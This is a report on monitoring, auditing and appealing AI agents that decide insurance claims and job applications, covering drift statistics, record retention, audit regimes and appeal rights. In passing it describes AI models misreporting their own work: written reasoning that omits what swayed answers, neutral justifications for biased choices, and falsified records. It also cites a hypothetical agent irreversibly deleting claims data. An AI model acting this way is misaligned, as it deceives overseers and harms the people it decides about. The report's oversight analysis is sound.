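None of these studies examined a working claims or hiring agent, and nobody seems to have shown publicly that any of these causes made such an agent drift. The rise in UnitedHealth's denials of nursing home care isn't an example of drift, because it followed the introduction of a new tool rather than a gradual change in an existing one.

The lack of published cases is only mildly reassuring, because deployers hold the records that would reveal drift and few have a reason to publish them. The experiments are good evidence that these things can happen, but they are little help in estimating how often.

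### Pinning versions and rerunning fixed cases

A pinned version is an exact model release that the deployer requests by name, instead of the vendor's latest. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked nine model makers in *Silent Updates* and found that five documented versions customers could pin. Only two published a list of which exact version each general name pointed to. DeepSeek's general name "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in 19 months.

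None of the nine let outsiders verify that they were using the model the company had evaluated. Pinning a model version also doesn't stop other parts of the service from changing. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. And vendors eventually retire old versions, so pinning mostly gives the deployer time to test the next one.

The deployer should give one version number to the whole package: the model, prompt, policy documents, tools and a copy of the memory. It can then rerun a fixed set of cases after every change, starting with those from the test before launch. *RADE* (2026) measures the difference between consecutive versions as the probability that a case gets a different outcome:

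*D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]*

Here *x* is a case, and *gₜ* and *gₜ₊₁* are the old and new versions of the agent. Suppose an update turns 15 refusals into payments and 15 payments into refusals in a set of 1,000 claims. The denial rate stays the same, but *D* is 3%, and experts can examine the 30 claims to see which version was right. The insurer should also run the old version twice on the same claims, because some decisions may change by chance.

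*D* does not detect a change in the amount. If the agent pays Laura AUD 150 instead of AUD 250, the outcome is still "pay", so the insurer needs to compare amounts and reasons too. *Test Before You Deploy* also recommends written rules that every version must satisfy. For a claims agent, one rule might be that every refusal quotes a clause from the customer's current policy.

Reruns should also happen on a schedule, since a vendor may not announce a change and the agent's memory grows even when the vendor changes nothing. During a rerun, the agent needs access to its live memory but must not save the test cases to it. Ma and colleagues ran their periodic checks this way. Adding some new cases is useful in case the developer has tuned the agent to the old ones.

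### Control charts for 5,000 claims a week

A control chart plots the denial rate each week and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit that chance would rarely produce. With a normal rate of 8% and 5,000 claims, the usual three-sigma limit is:

*0.08 + 3√(0.08 × 0.92 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0915, or 9.15%*

If the true refusal rate rises to 9%, the agent refuses 50 more claims a week, but the chance of an alarm in any given week is only about 36%. The average wait for an alarm is nearly three weeks, and there is a 17% chance that four weeks pass without one.

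A smaller rise is much harder to detect. At a refusal rate of 8.5%, the agent refuses 25 more claims a week, but the chart raises an alarm in only about one week in 20. By the first alarm, the agent has typically refused 500 extra claims.

A cumulative-sum chart does better because it remembers small excesses. If *d* is the number of denials in week *t*, the insurer calculates:

*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − 410)*

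A normal week has 400 denials, and the extra ten absorb some of the random variation. The alarm sounds when *S* passes 96, about five standard deviations of the weekly count. If the true denial rate is 8.5%, *S* grows by about 15 a week and the alarm sounds after about seven weeks instead of 20. At 9%, both charts take about three weeks, so tracking *S* mainly helps catch small, lasting changes sooner. If nothing changed, either chart would give a false alarm less than once a decade.

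These figures assume that claims are independent, but one storm can produce hundreds of similar claims. The insurer should therefore measure how much its weekly rate varies and widen the limits if necessary. It should also keep comparing new weeks with a period whose decisions it has checked, because it can miss a slow rise if it resets the normal rate every month.

### Separating drift from a changed mix

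Suppose food claims are 10% of the total, and the agent denies 17% of them and 7% of all other claims. Its overall denial rate is 8%. If a storm then raises food claims to 20% of the total, the overall rate rises to 9%, even though the agent treats each type of claim as before.

The population stability index (PSI), a measure common in credit scoring, shows how much a mix has changed:

*PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)*

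Here *eᵢ* is the earlier share of category *i* and *aᵢ* is its share now. For the storm, the index is 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.1) − 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so an insurer that relied on the rule would dismiss the shift that explains the whole rise.

The better check is to apply this month's refusal rates to the earlier mix of claims. In this example the adjusted rate is still 8%, so the change in mix explains the whole rise. If the adjusted rate had also risen, the insurer would need to rerun its fixed cases. PSI is still an easy way to scan many fields at once, such as claim size, region and the agent's fraud scores.

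### Tracking each group separately

Suppose 250 of the 5,000 weekly claims come from customers who write in Spanish, and their denial rate rises from 8% to 11%. The overall rate rises only to 8.15%, so the change will almost certainly not stand out on the main chart.

A separate chart for this group has a limit of about 13.2%, or 33 denials, and detects the rise in only about one week in six or seven. A cumulative-sum chart shortens the average time to detection from more than six weeks to just under five. Pooling four weeks of claims lowers the limit to about 10.6% and gives each four-week check roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting the rise. Tracking many groups produces more false alarms, around three a year for 20 groups of this size on weekly three-sigma charts.

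Separate tracking is even more important in hiring. If an agent always sends a recruiter its top 60 applicants, the overall selection rate depends only on how many people apply. An update could halve the number of women among the 60 without changing that rate. The employer needs to track each group's selection rate and impact ratio, and compare them for similar jobs.

### Update notices and monitoring duties

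Colorado's new act defines a "material update" by a developer as a change that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the system's relevant outputs or performance, or its stated intended use. This can include changes to model parameters, default settings or documentation. It excludes routine maintenance and bug fixes that have no such effect.

The developer can announce an update in public release notes if it also tells each deployer directly that the notes exist. After an adverse outcome, a person can ask the deployer which version of the system it used, if the system has a version number. The answer could help her lawyer find other people who were refused by the same version.

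These duties apply from 1 January 2027, though the court order in the xAI case may delay enforcement. Developers must supply monitoring instructions where applicable, but the act doesn't expressly require deployers to monitor anything, which is a bigger gap for detecting drift. If an agent changes because of its memory or its reviewers, there may be no update to announce.

From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. Developers must have a plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. If a system keeps learning after launch, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later decisions, as can happen when a system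 learns from hurried approvals.

Under the EU AI Act, a change to an AI system is a "substantial modification" if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment. Changes that result from the system's own learning don't count if the developer planned and documented them in advance. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and a deployer that makes one takes on the developer's duties.

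Abraham and Bucknall object that terms such as "substantial" rarely come with measurable thresholds. They propose a full re-evaluation when capabilities or refusals change by more than a set amount, updated documentation when behaviour drifts, and a logged disclosure whenever someone changes a component such as a prompt or filter. Thresholds would make the duty easier to enforce, but they acknowledge that developers could learn to keep their systems stable only on the test prompts.

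Neither act is likely to cover a claims agent like Laura's. In their model bulletin, the American insurance commissioners do expect insurers to check for drift, but they set no statistical test.

### When to pause, roll back or retest

The insurer should decide in advance what each warning will trigger:

| What happens | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| Someone plans to change the model, prompt, policy documents or tools | Retests the whole package before the change goes live |
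| The denial rate crosses its limit, but a changed mix explains it | Keeps the agent running and checks a sample of the new cases |
| The rate crosses its limit and the mix does not explain it | Sends all refusals to staff and reruns the fixed cases |
| The fixed cases show new wrongful refusals | Rolls back to the last version that passed |
| One group's rate crosses its limit | Has experts review a sample of that group's refusals within days, and pauses refusals of the affected claim type if they find errors |
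| The agent falsifies a record or relies on the wrong policy | Pauses at once, without waiting for a statistical alarm |

Staff who take over the refusals should judge each file without seeing the agent's recommendation, or they may confirm the same mistakes.

A rollback has to restore the prompt, documents and memory along with the model. If the insurer restores only the model, the old version will read the notes the drifting version wrote, and experiments by Menon and colleagues suggest it may continue the drift. The insurer should also practise a rollback before it needs one. If the vendor has retired the old model, staff will have to take over until a new version passes.

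Sometimes the adjusted denial rate rises even though the agent decides the fixed cases as it did before. The set may lack the kind of claim behind the rise, so the insurer should have experts independently decide recent refusals and then add them to the set. It should also check whether the reviewers have become stricter while the agent stayed the same.

Before restarting, the agent should meet the original launch conditions on cases it has not seen. The insurer also needs to record when the drift probably began, which may be weeks before the alarm, so that it can find the customers the agent has wrongly refused since then.

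## Keeping records and auditing the agent

An insurer that learns its agent has wrongly refused claims for several weeks can find the affected customers only if it kept records of the agent's decisions. Auditors need the same records. In an audit, someone who can report failure checks the agent and its records against a stated standard.

### What to keep from one denied claim

Suppose the insurer refuses Laura's claim for spoiled food because the agent checked the wrong weather station, and an auditor asks about the refusal a year later.

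| Record | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Did Laura mistype her address, or did the agent misread it? |
| Documents retrieved | Did the agent apply her current policy or last year's? |
| Instructions and memory | Had a manager just told the agent to be alert to fraud? |
| Model and version | Which other customers' claims did the same version decide? |
| Tool calls and their results | Which weather station did the agent check? |
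| Output | Did the agent recommend refusal, or did the handler reject a recommendation to pay? |
| Reviewer's actions and time spent | Did the handler open the storm record, or sign after two seconds? |
| Notice sent | What reason did Laura get, and when did her time to appeal begin? |

The insurer should keep a copy of what each tool returned, not just a link. If the weather service has corrected its figures since the refusal, an auditor who follows the link will find a storm that was missing from the data the agent used.

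*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a similar log that also records the agent's goals and permissions before it starts. In the paper's example, an agent writes emails to customers, a language model decides when to ask a person for approval, and the log includes that decision. A claims agent that chooses which files go to staff needs the same record, especially for the files it didn't send.

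Lawmakers are starting to ask for records of the reviewer's work too. A committee of state insurance legislators has proposed a model law that would make insurers keep detailed records of what human professionals did in each decision, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*. Several insurance trade associations oppose the proposal.

The agent also must not be able to change its own log. In the minutes in NAIC (2026), Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov asked about an agent that irreversibly deletes an insurer's claims data to free storage space. If the log were in a separate system where the agent could add entries but not edit or delete them, the insurer could at least find out what happened.

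### Why an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, but an auditor can't assume that this text explains a refusal. The model generates it just as it generates its answer, and nothing guarantees that it mentions everything that affected the answer. Cheng and colleagues list "reasoning traces" among the records that make an agent accountable, but they offer no evidence that the traces are reliable.

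In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When the models switched to the answer a hint suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so these percentages may not apply to a current agent. But Karvonen and Marks found a similar problem in their hiring experiments, where models gave neutral justifications for biased choices.

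The agent's reasoning is still useful for finding mistakes. For example, an auditor who sees the wrong weather station in it knows where to look. But the auditor learns very little from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious.

A controlled rerun is better evidence. The auditor replaces the wrong station's record with the right one, keeps everything else the same and runs Laura's claim 20 times with each record. If the agent refuses all 20 claims with the wrong record and pays all 20 with the right one, the wrong record caused the refusals. The auditor can do this only if the insurer kept the inputs, instructions and model version, and the vendor still offers that model.

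### How long to keep the records

| Rule | What to keep | Minimum period | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Records showing compliance | Three years | Applies from 1 January 2027; caught up in a lawsuit |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | Six months | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The developer's technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
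| California civil rights regulations | Applications, personnel records, and data the automated system used or produced | Four years | In force since October 2025 |
| California insurance claims rules | Files detailed enough to reconstruct events and their dates | The current year and the previous four | In force |

The EU's six-month retention period is short for a decision that someone may challenge in court. The age claim against Workday covers applications going back to September 2020, but the court did not let other applicants join until May 2025. By then, an employer that deleted its logs after six months would have had only the most recent six months of records, and one that deleted them after three years would have lost the first 20 months.

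American companies generally have to stop deleting relevant records once they expect a lawsuit. Workday has therefore had that duty since at least 2023, but an employer that used its software and did not expect a lawsuit might have kept deleting its records.

A deployer should keep the full record of an adverse outcome until the person affected can no longer appeal or sue. Its contract should also require the vendor to hand over the logs before the contract ends, because the vendor may delete them afterwards.

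### Privacy and missing group data

Long retention conflicts with privacy law. Under the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. Laura's log contains little sensitive data, but a health insurer's log may contain several copies of a patient's clinical notes because the agent retrieved them at different steps.

A reasonable compromise is to restrict access to the full record, delete it when the time for a challenge has passed, and keep a short entry with the outcome, amount, date and version. The insurer needs these entries for approved claims too, because an auditor can't tell from refusals alone whether the agent refuses one group more often than another.

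A second conflict is over whether to collect data about race, disability and other group characteristics. Not collecting this data protects people from its misuse but makes bias hard to test for, as in the Workday case, where ages were missing.

An employer can ask applicants for this information voluntarily and store the answers where neither the agent nor the recruiters can see them. A separate team then uses random numbers to link the answers to outcomes and gives the auditor only the data the test requires. People who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer, so the auditor should report how many applicants declined and whether the agent rejected them more often than those who answered.

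The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems allow developers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data won't work. Developers must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The European Commission proposed widening this permission as part of the 2026 amendment, so deployers should check the final text.

### Who can examine an agent

| Kind of check | Access | Independence | Standard | Power to compel change |
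|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially everything, including staff | Weak, but better if the auditor reports to the board | Company policy and the law | The board can order changes |
| Independent audit | Whatever the contract allows | Better, though the company usually chooses and pays the auditor | The contract, or a law that requires the audit | Usually none |
| Regulator's examination | Legal power to demand records from the deployer, but often not from its suppliers | Strong | The laws the regulator enforces | Orders and penalties |
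| Court discovery | Records relevant to the lawsuit | Strong, since the opposing side asks for them | The legal claims in the case | None until a court rules or the parties settle |

Internal audit is the only one of these that can routinely catch an error within weeks, but managers can ignore it. Imsirovic told the insurance regulators that a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence of good governance if it never leads anyone to change anything. He would ask to see an example of a person challenging or stopping the agent.

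Discovery can reach material that a company probably wouldn't show an auditor it had hired, such as UnitedHealth's records of how it disciplined staff. But discovery comes years late and covers only what the plaintiffs allege. An independent audit can happen sooner, and if the law requires publication, outsiders can read the result. New York City has tried this for hiring tools.

### New York City's bias audits

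New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job in the city must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

The audit calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Null Compliance* (2024), the main study of how employers responded to the law, calls this a "disparate impact audit" because the audit measures only that kind of bias. The audit does not cover age or disability, or check whether the tool picks people who can do the job. The audit has no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although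 discrimination law still applies.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. Ten weeks after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find audits from only five companies. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators later searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

These figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. A retailer whose agent ranks 2,000 applicants could say that its recruiter treats the ranking as one factor among several, and publish no audit. It doesn't have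 to announce or explain that decision. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has a tool it considers exempt, or is breaking the law.

An employer also has reason to prefer the exemption, because publishing a low impact ratio could give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so the fines could exceed $500,000 in a year, but only if the city enforces the law.

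New York City mostly did not enforce Local Law 144, its law on AI hiring tools, for the first two years. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the right department. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the comptroller's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective".

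Even without the misrouted calls, an agency that waits for complaints will miss the employers that tell applicants least.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better complaint handling and more active checks should help, but they won't stop employers from deciding that their own tools are exempt. The city has a similar weakness in its own offices. City & State (2026) reported in August that another state audit found New York relies on city agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the city's annual report in March had listed a record number of tools.

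### The insurance commissioners' evaluation tool

The state insurance commissioners took a different approach and wrote a questionnaire for regulators to use when they examine insurers. They called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, then renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Version 5.0, from August 2026, has four parts:

- **Exhibit A** asks how many AI systems the insurer uses in each area, such as claims or pricing, and which models directly affect consumers or finances.
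- **Exhibit B** covers governance, including the board's role, testing, suppliers and complaints. It also asks whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced the AI.
- **Exhibit C** asks for details of each high-risk model, including its version, limitations, last test date and any regulatory action over its use.
- **Exhibit D** lists the kinds of data behind the models, from weather records to social media, and asks where they came from.

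Twelve states tested the questionnaire from March to September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others used it as a separate inquiry. They mostly questioned insurers based in their own state, according to Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026).

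Insurers objected before the pilot began. Eight trade associations asked for another draft and a chance to comment on it before any state started, in a December 2025 letter titled *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. Hilton lists further complaints in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*: participation was optional for states but not for companies, the pilot had no fixed length, and its findings might lead to penalties. Insurers also worried about confidentiality. Regulators answered that they would use their examination powers to protect the information, according to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*.

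The complaint about penalties is understandable for a trial of draft questions, but a regulator can hardly ignore unlawful refusals it discovers during a pilot. Consumer advocates had the opposite complaint. *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025) called the commissioners' work on AI "devoid of any guidance".

The results published by August concern the questionnaire itself, not how well insurers govern their AI. After feedback from states and companies, the commissioners' staff clarified several definitions, added one for agentic AI, and explicitly asked for an inventory of models. They also added a question on how the insurer ensures it can explain a model's decisions. States could change the questions, so answers from different states may be hard to compare.

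The questionnaire still has weaknesses for checking claims agents. Insurers set the criteria for which models count as high-risk, so they have some of the discretion that New York employers have, although a regulator can ask for the full inventory and challenge the classification. Exhibit A counts generative and agentic models together, so the regulator has to read the descriptions to tell a tool that drafts letters from an agent that pays claims. No exhibit includes a request for a sample of individual decisions, but examiners already pull claim files in ordinary examinations and could ask for the agent's logs with them.

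The commissioners planned two more rounds of public comment in the autumn and a vote on version 7.0 at their national meeting in November. Insurers should check the outcome of that vote before preparing their answers. Lawson and colleagues explain that adoption would leave each state to decide whether to use the questionnaire, and that insurers must respond to the states that do. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, nevertheless described November as the start of a nationwide rollout. Regulators keep the answers confidential, so a customer like Laura would not learn what her insurer had told them.

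### What a useful audit would require

Suppose an insurer decides 5,000 claims a week and refuses 400 of them. The auditor, not the insurer, should draw a random sample from the complete list of a year's refusals, including those that nobody appealed. If about 5% of refusals are wrong and the auditor wants to measure that share to within two percentage points, the sample size is:

*n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456*

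Two experts who each spend six minutes on every file would need about 91 hours in total, which is a modest amount of work for an insurer of this size. A smaller sample of paid claims would show whether the agent pays people too little.

Comparing groups takes many more files. Suppose 8% of refusals to Spanish-speaking customers are wrong, compared with 5% for everyone else. The auditor needs about 1,050 refusals from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If Spanish-speaking customers file 250 claims a week and the agent refuses 8% of them, a year produces 1,040 refusals. The auditor should therefore review all of them, and say if a group is too small for a reliable answer.

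The auditor needs the complete logs, a test copy of the agent for controlled reruns, and private conversations with the reviewers. The insurer has to get the vendor to agree to this access before buying the agent. The insurer should also list every tool that influences a claim and give a reason for leaving any of them out of the audit, so that exemptions are at least visible.

The published summary should include the error rates with their margins, the results for each group, the number of people whose group is unknown, the versions tested and the tools left out. The insurer can withhold its fraud rules and anything that identifies a customer.

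A named manager should have a deadline to fix each problem the auditor finds, and the auditor should return within about three months to test a new sample. An independent auditor usually can't order changes, so the board should decide in advance what happens if the agent fails again. The simplest rule for a claims agent is that it stops recommending refusals until it passes.

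## Handling appeals and correcting past decisions

Suppose the auditor finds 23 wrong refusals among the 456 files. At that rate, the insurer wrongly refused about 1,000 claims in the year, but the auditor can identify only 23 of them. The other customers will get their money only if they appeal to the insurer or the insurer looks for them.

### What the notice must contain

An appeal starts with a notice, because a person who doesn't know why she lost can't say what went wrong. From 1 January 2027, a new Colorado act will give deployers 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the decision and the agent's role in it. The notice must also explain the person's rights and how to find out the agent's name, its developer and the personal data it used.

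The act does not expressly require deployers to give reasons. That requirement comes from the attorney general's rules, which still seem to be drafts. In the August draft, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) asked for the principal reasons and rejected a reference to the company's "internal standards or policies" as too vague. The deployer would also have to name any fact that led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580, and list whatever was missing from an incomplete file. A deployer that cannot accurately explain how its agent influenced the outcome would break the rule.

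The draft would also make companies name each source of personal data, down to the particular data broker or court. Crenshaw objects that the October version assumes a company knows where its vendors got their data, and wants companies to disclose only categories such as "public records". Tracing every source is a lot of work for a company with many vendors, but a person whose file contains a stranger's debt needs to know which company put it there.

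The GDPR already gives people in the EU a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice clarified that right in February 2025. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too low. The court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling, which requires an explanation that enables her to understand and challenge the decision.

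datenschutz-notizen, a German privacy site, quotes the court's test, under which the customer can demand the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A mathematical formula alone is not enough. The court suggested that a company could instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must take the information to an authority or court, which balances the interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. Under Colorado's act, by contrast, the company can withhold the secret itself and only has to tell the person that it has done so.

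Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone seriously affected by a decision made using a high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help as well as fully automated ones. In practice it should start on 2 December 2027, when the rules on which systems are high-risk apply. A claimant could argue that it already applies, because Article 86 is in a different chapter, which had a start date of August 2026. Laura could not use the right in either case, because a property claims agent is not on the high-risk list.

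### A usable reason and an empty one

| Decision | Empty reason | Usable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laura's food claim | "No qualifying event occurred" | "The Murray Bridge weather station recorded no storm that day" |
| Nursing home stay | "More days are not medically necessary" | "Your therapist's note of 18 July says you can climb stairs alone" |
| Job application | "We considered your employment information" | "We found four months of relevant experience, and the job requires twelve" |

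A usable reason contains a fact that the person can check. Laura can see at once that Murray Bridge is more than an hour's drive from her house in Adelaide. The patient's family can ask the therapist about the note, and the applicant can point to a job that the agent missed.

The job example comes from Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's rules by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas. Thornhill argues that naming a type of data does not explain why it counted against someone. By that standard, some of the attorney general's examples are weak. Under the August draft, "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough, but an applicant could not tell from that phrase whether she had worked too briefly or the agent had misread a date.

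In another of the draft's sample notices, an insurer tells a homeowner that it denied her claim because of her claims history and "inferences about your likelihood of submitting future claims". An insurer that owes money for a burst pipe can't normally keep it because the customer might claim again. The draft warns that its examples do not imply that the reasons are lawful. The notice is useful because it gives the customer a reason she may be able to challenge, and she would have good reason to take it to a lawyer right away.

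### Where an adverse outcome can go next

| Adverse outcome | Who reconsiders it | Who decides if the person still disagrees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial by most private US health plans | The insurer or plan | An independent reviewer, mainly for medical disputes | In force |
| Medicare Advantage denial | The insurer | An independent reviewer, who gets the file automatically | In force |
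| Property claim in Australia | The insurer | A free ombudsman | In force |
| Solely automated decision under the GDPR | A person at the deployer | A data protection authority or court | In force |
| Decision under California's privacy rules | A person who can overturn it, unless the business offers an opt-out or an exception applies | No independent reviewer | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Decision under Colorado's act | A person, "to the extent commercially reasonable" | No independent reviewer | Applies from 1 January 2027; caught up in a lawsuit |
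| Job rejection in most US states | Usually nobody | An equality agency or court, for discrimination | In force |

American health insurance has the most developed appeals process. A patient with private cover usually has 180 days to appeal to the insurer. If the insurer upholds its denial, the patient has four months to request an external review by an independent organisation. The organisation normally decides within 45 days, or within 72 hours if the case is urgent, and its decision binds the insurer.

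External review mostly covers disputes that involve medical judgement. If an insurer's agent records a medical refusal as "insufficient documentation", the patient could therefore lose both a clinician's review and an independent review.

In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own denial must send the file to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. This rule is sensible because patients may be too ill to appeal twice.

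Colorado's right to human review will mostly matter outside insurance, since most insurers are exempt. Under the August draft, a company would have 45 days to act on a request to see or correct personal data. If the company got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it, the person's statement that the data is wrong would be enough to have it corrected. The company would then have to decide again with the corrected data and, where possible, suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime. This could stop a landlord from ending a lease over a false record.

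The act does not let people correct opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant whose score is low but whose facts are accurate can only ask for human review, and she would need to know the score to make a good case. Crenshaw wants companies to disclose the types of data behind a score but not the score itself, arguing that someone could use the score to work out how the model operates. One applicant's score reveals very little about a model. Thousands of scores might help a fraud ring, but a company can watch for bulk requests without refusing everyone.

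California gives people the right to learn the agent's specific output and how the business used it, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. The state's privacy regulations don't include a right to correct data specifically for these decisions, though its privacy law has a general one. As in the EU, these rights mostly don't apply if a human was properly involved in the decision.

Rejected job applicants have almost no way to challenge the decision. Most cannot appeal to the employer, California's right to appeal does not cover many hiring tools, and equality agencies can act only on discrimination, not on ordinary mistakes. Colorado's act gives some applicants a human review, but the employer may fill the job before the review begins. To make appeals useful, employers could send rejections a week before making offers, or promise successful appellants an interview for the next similar vacancy.

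### How many denials people appeal

The best figures on appeals come from American health insurance. The table uses two analyses of federal data by KFF, a health policy research organisation: *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that were fully or partly reversed.

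| Type of cover | Denials | Share appealed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, requests for approval, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, requests for approval, 2022 | 72,000 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | About 85 million | 0.3% | 34% |

The HealthCare.gov figures cover plans that people buy on the federal insurance marketplace. They count claims sent after treatment, so they are not directly comparable with the other two rows. Only 5% of the reasons for these denials concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate claim. Many of the 85 million denials were probably not worth appealing.

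Some patients don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert. Marketplace customers filed at least 5,881 external appeals in 2024, about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld.

Appeal results vary widely even within one type of insurance. Among large Medicare Advantage insurers, KFF found that overturn rates ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare, patients and providers won 64% of appeals over medical equipment but only 22% of those over certain hospital outpatient services.

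There is less data on appeals for other types of coverage. California's health plan regulator reports that about seven in ten patients who ask for its independent medical review get the treatment they requested, including cases where the insurer gives in before the review is decided. Federal law also requires employer health plans to report transparency data, but the government has not yet started collecting it. There seem to be no comparable national figures for property claims, and none at all for job applications.

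### What a high overturn rate can and cannot tell you

The 80.7% does not mean that four out of five Medicare Advantage denials are wrong, for the same reason that UnitedHealth's supposed 90% error rate was unreliable. Two invented insurers show how far the overturn rate can mislead:

- **Insurer A** issues 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong. Forty of the wrongly refused customers appeal and win, and ten others appeal and lose. Its overturn rate is 80%, but only 10% of its denials were wrong.
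- **Insurer B** also issues 1,000 denials, of which 500 are wrong. Only 20 of the wrongly refused customers appeal, along with 20 others, and its reviewers put right just eight cases. Its overturn rate is 20%, although half its denials were wrong.

An appeal can also succeed because of new evidence. If a doctor forgot to attach a scan and sends it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right to refuse the first request. KFF mentions missing documents as another possible explanation for the high Medicare Advantage figure. An insurer should record why each appeal succeeded, since only some of the reasons point to a fault in its agent.

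Even a fair and generous appeals process corrects few errors if few people use it. If *N* is the number of wrong denials, *a* the share that people appeal and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed, then:

*corrected denials = N × a × s*

If 1,000 people are wrongly denied, 1% of them appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, appeals correct eight denials. If 11% appeal, which is close to the Medicare Advantage rate, appeals correct 88 denials and leave 912 in place. To correct half of the wrong denials, 62.5% of the people affected would have to appeal.

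Reviewing past decisions after a successful appeal matters more when an agent made them. A tired clerk's mistakes differ from one file to the next, so each needs its own correction. If an agent misreads one clause in the same way 1,000 times, one successful appeal is enough to reveal the fault, and the insurer could use its own records to correct the other 999 cases. Those cases stay uncorrected if the appeals team just pays the customer who appealed and closes the file.

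### AI on both sides of an appeal

Writing an appeal used to take an evening and some knowledge of insurance. Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Claimable, both launched in 2024, use AI to draft one from a denial letter and the patient's records. Claimable has advertised a success rate of about 80%, but Medicare Advantage patients who appeal succeed at roughly the same rate overall, so the figure doesn't show that the software writes better appeals. The software may still be valuable if it helps patients file appeals they would not otherwise have written.

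If an AI-written appeal cites a medical study that the tool invented, the insurer may stop believing the rest of the letter, even when the patient's records prove her case. The patient should check every source before sending the appeal, and the insurer should judge it on the records rather than the writing.

Easier appeals would also mean many more of them. If customers appeal 1% of an insurer's 400 weekly refusals, and each appeal takes half an hour, staff spend two hours a week on appeals. If customers appeal 25%, staff spend 50 hours. The insurer will be tempted to let an agent answer the appeals, and a wrong decision could stand while one machine responds to appeals written by another.

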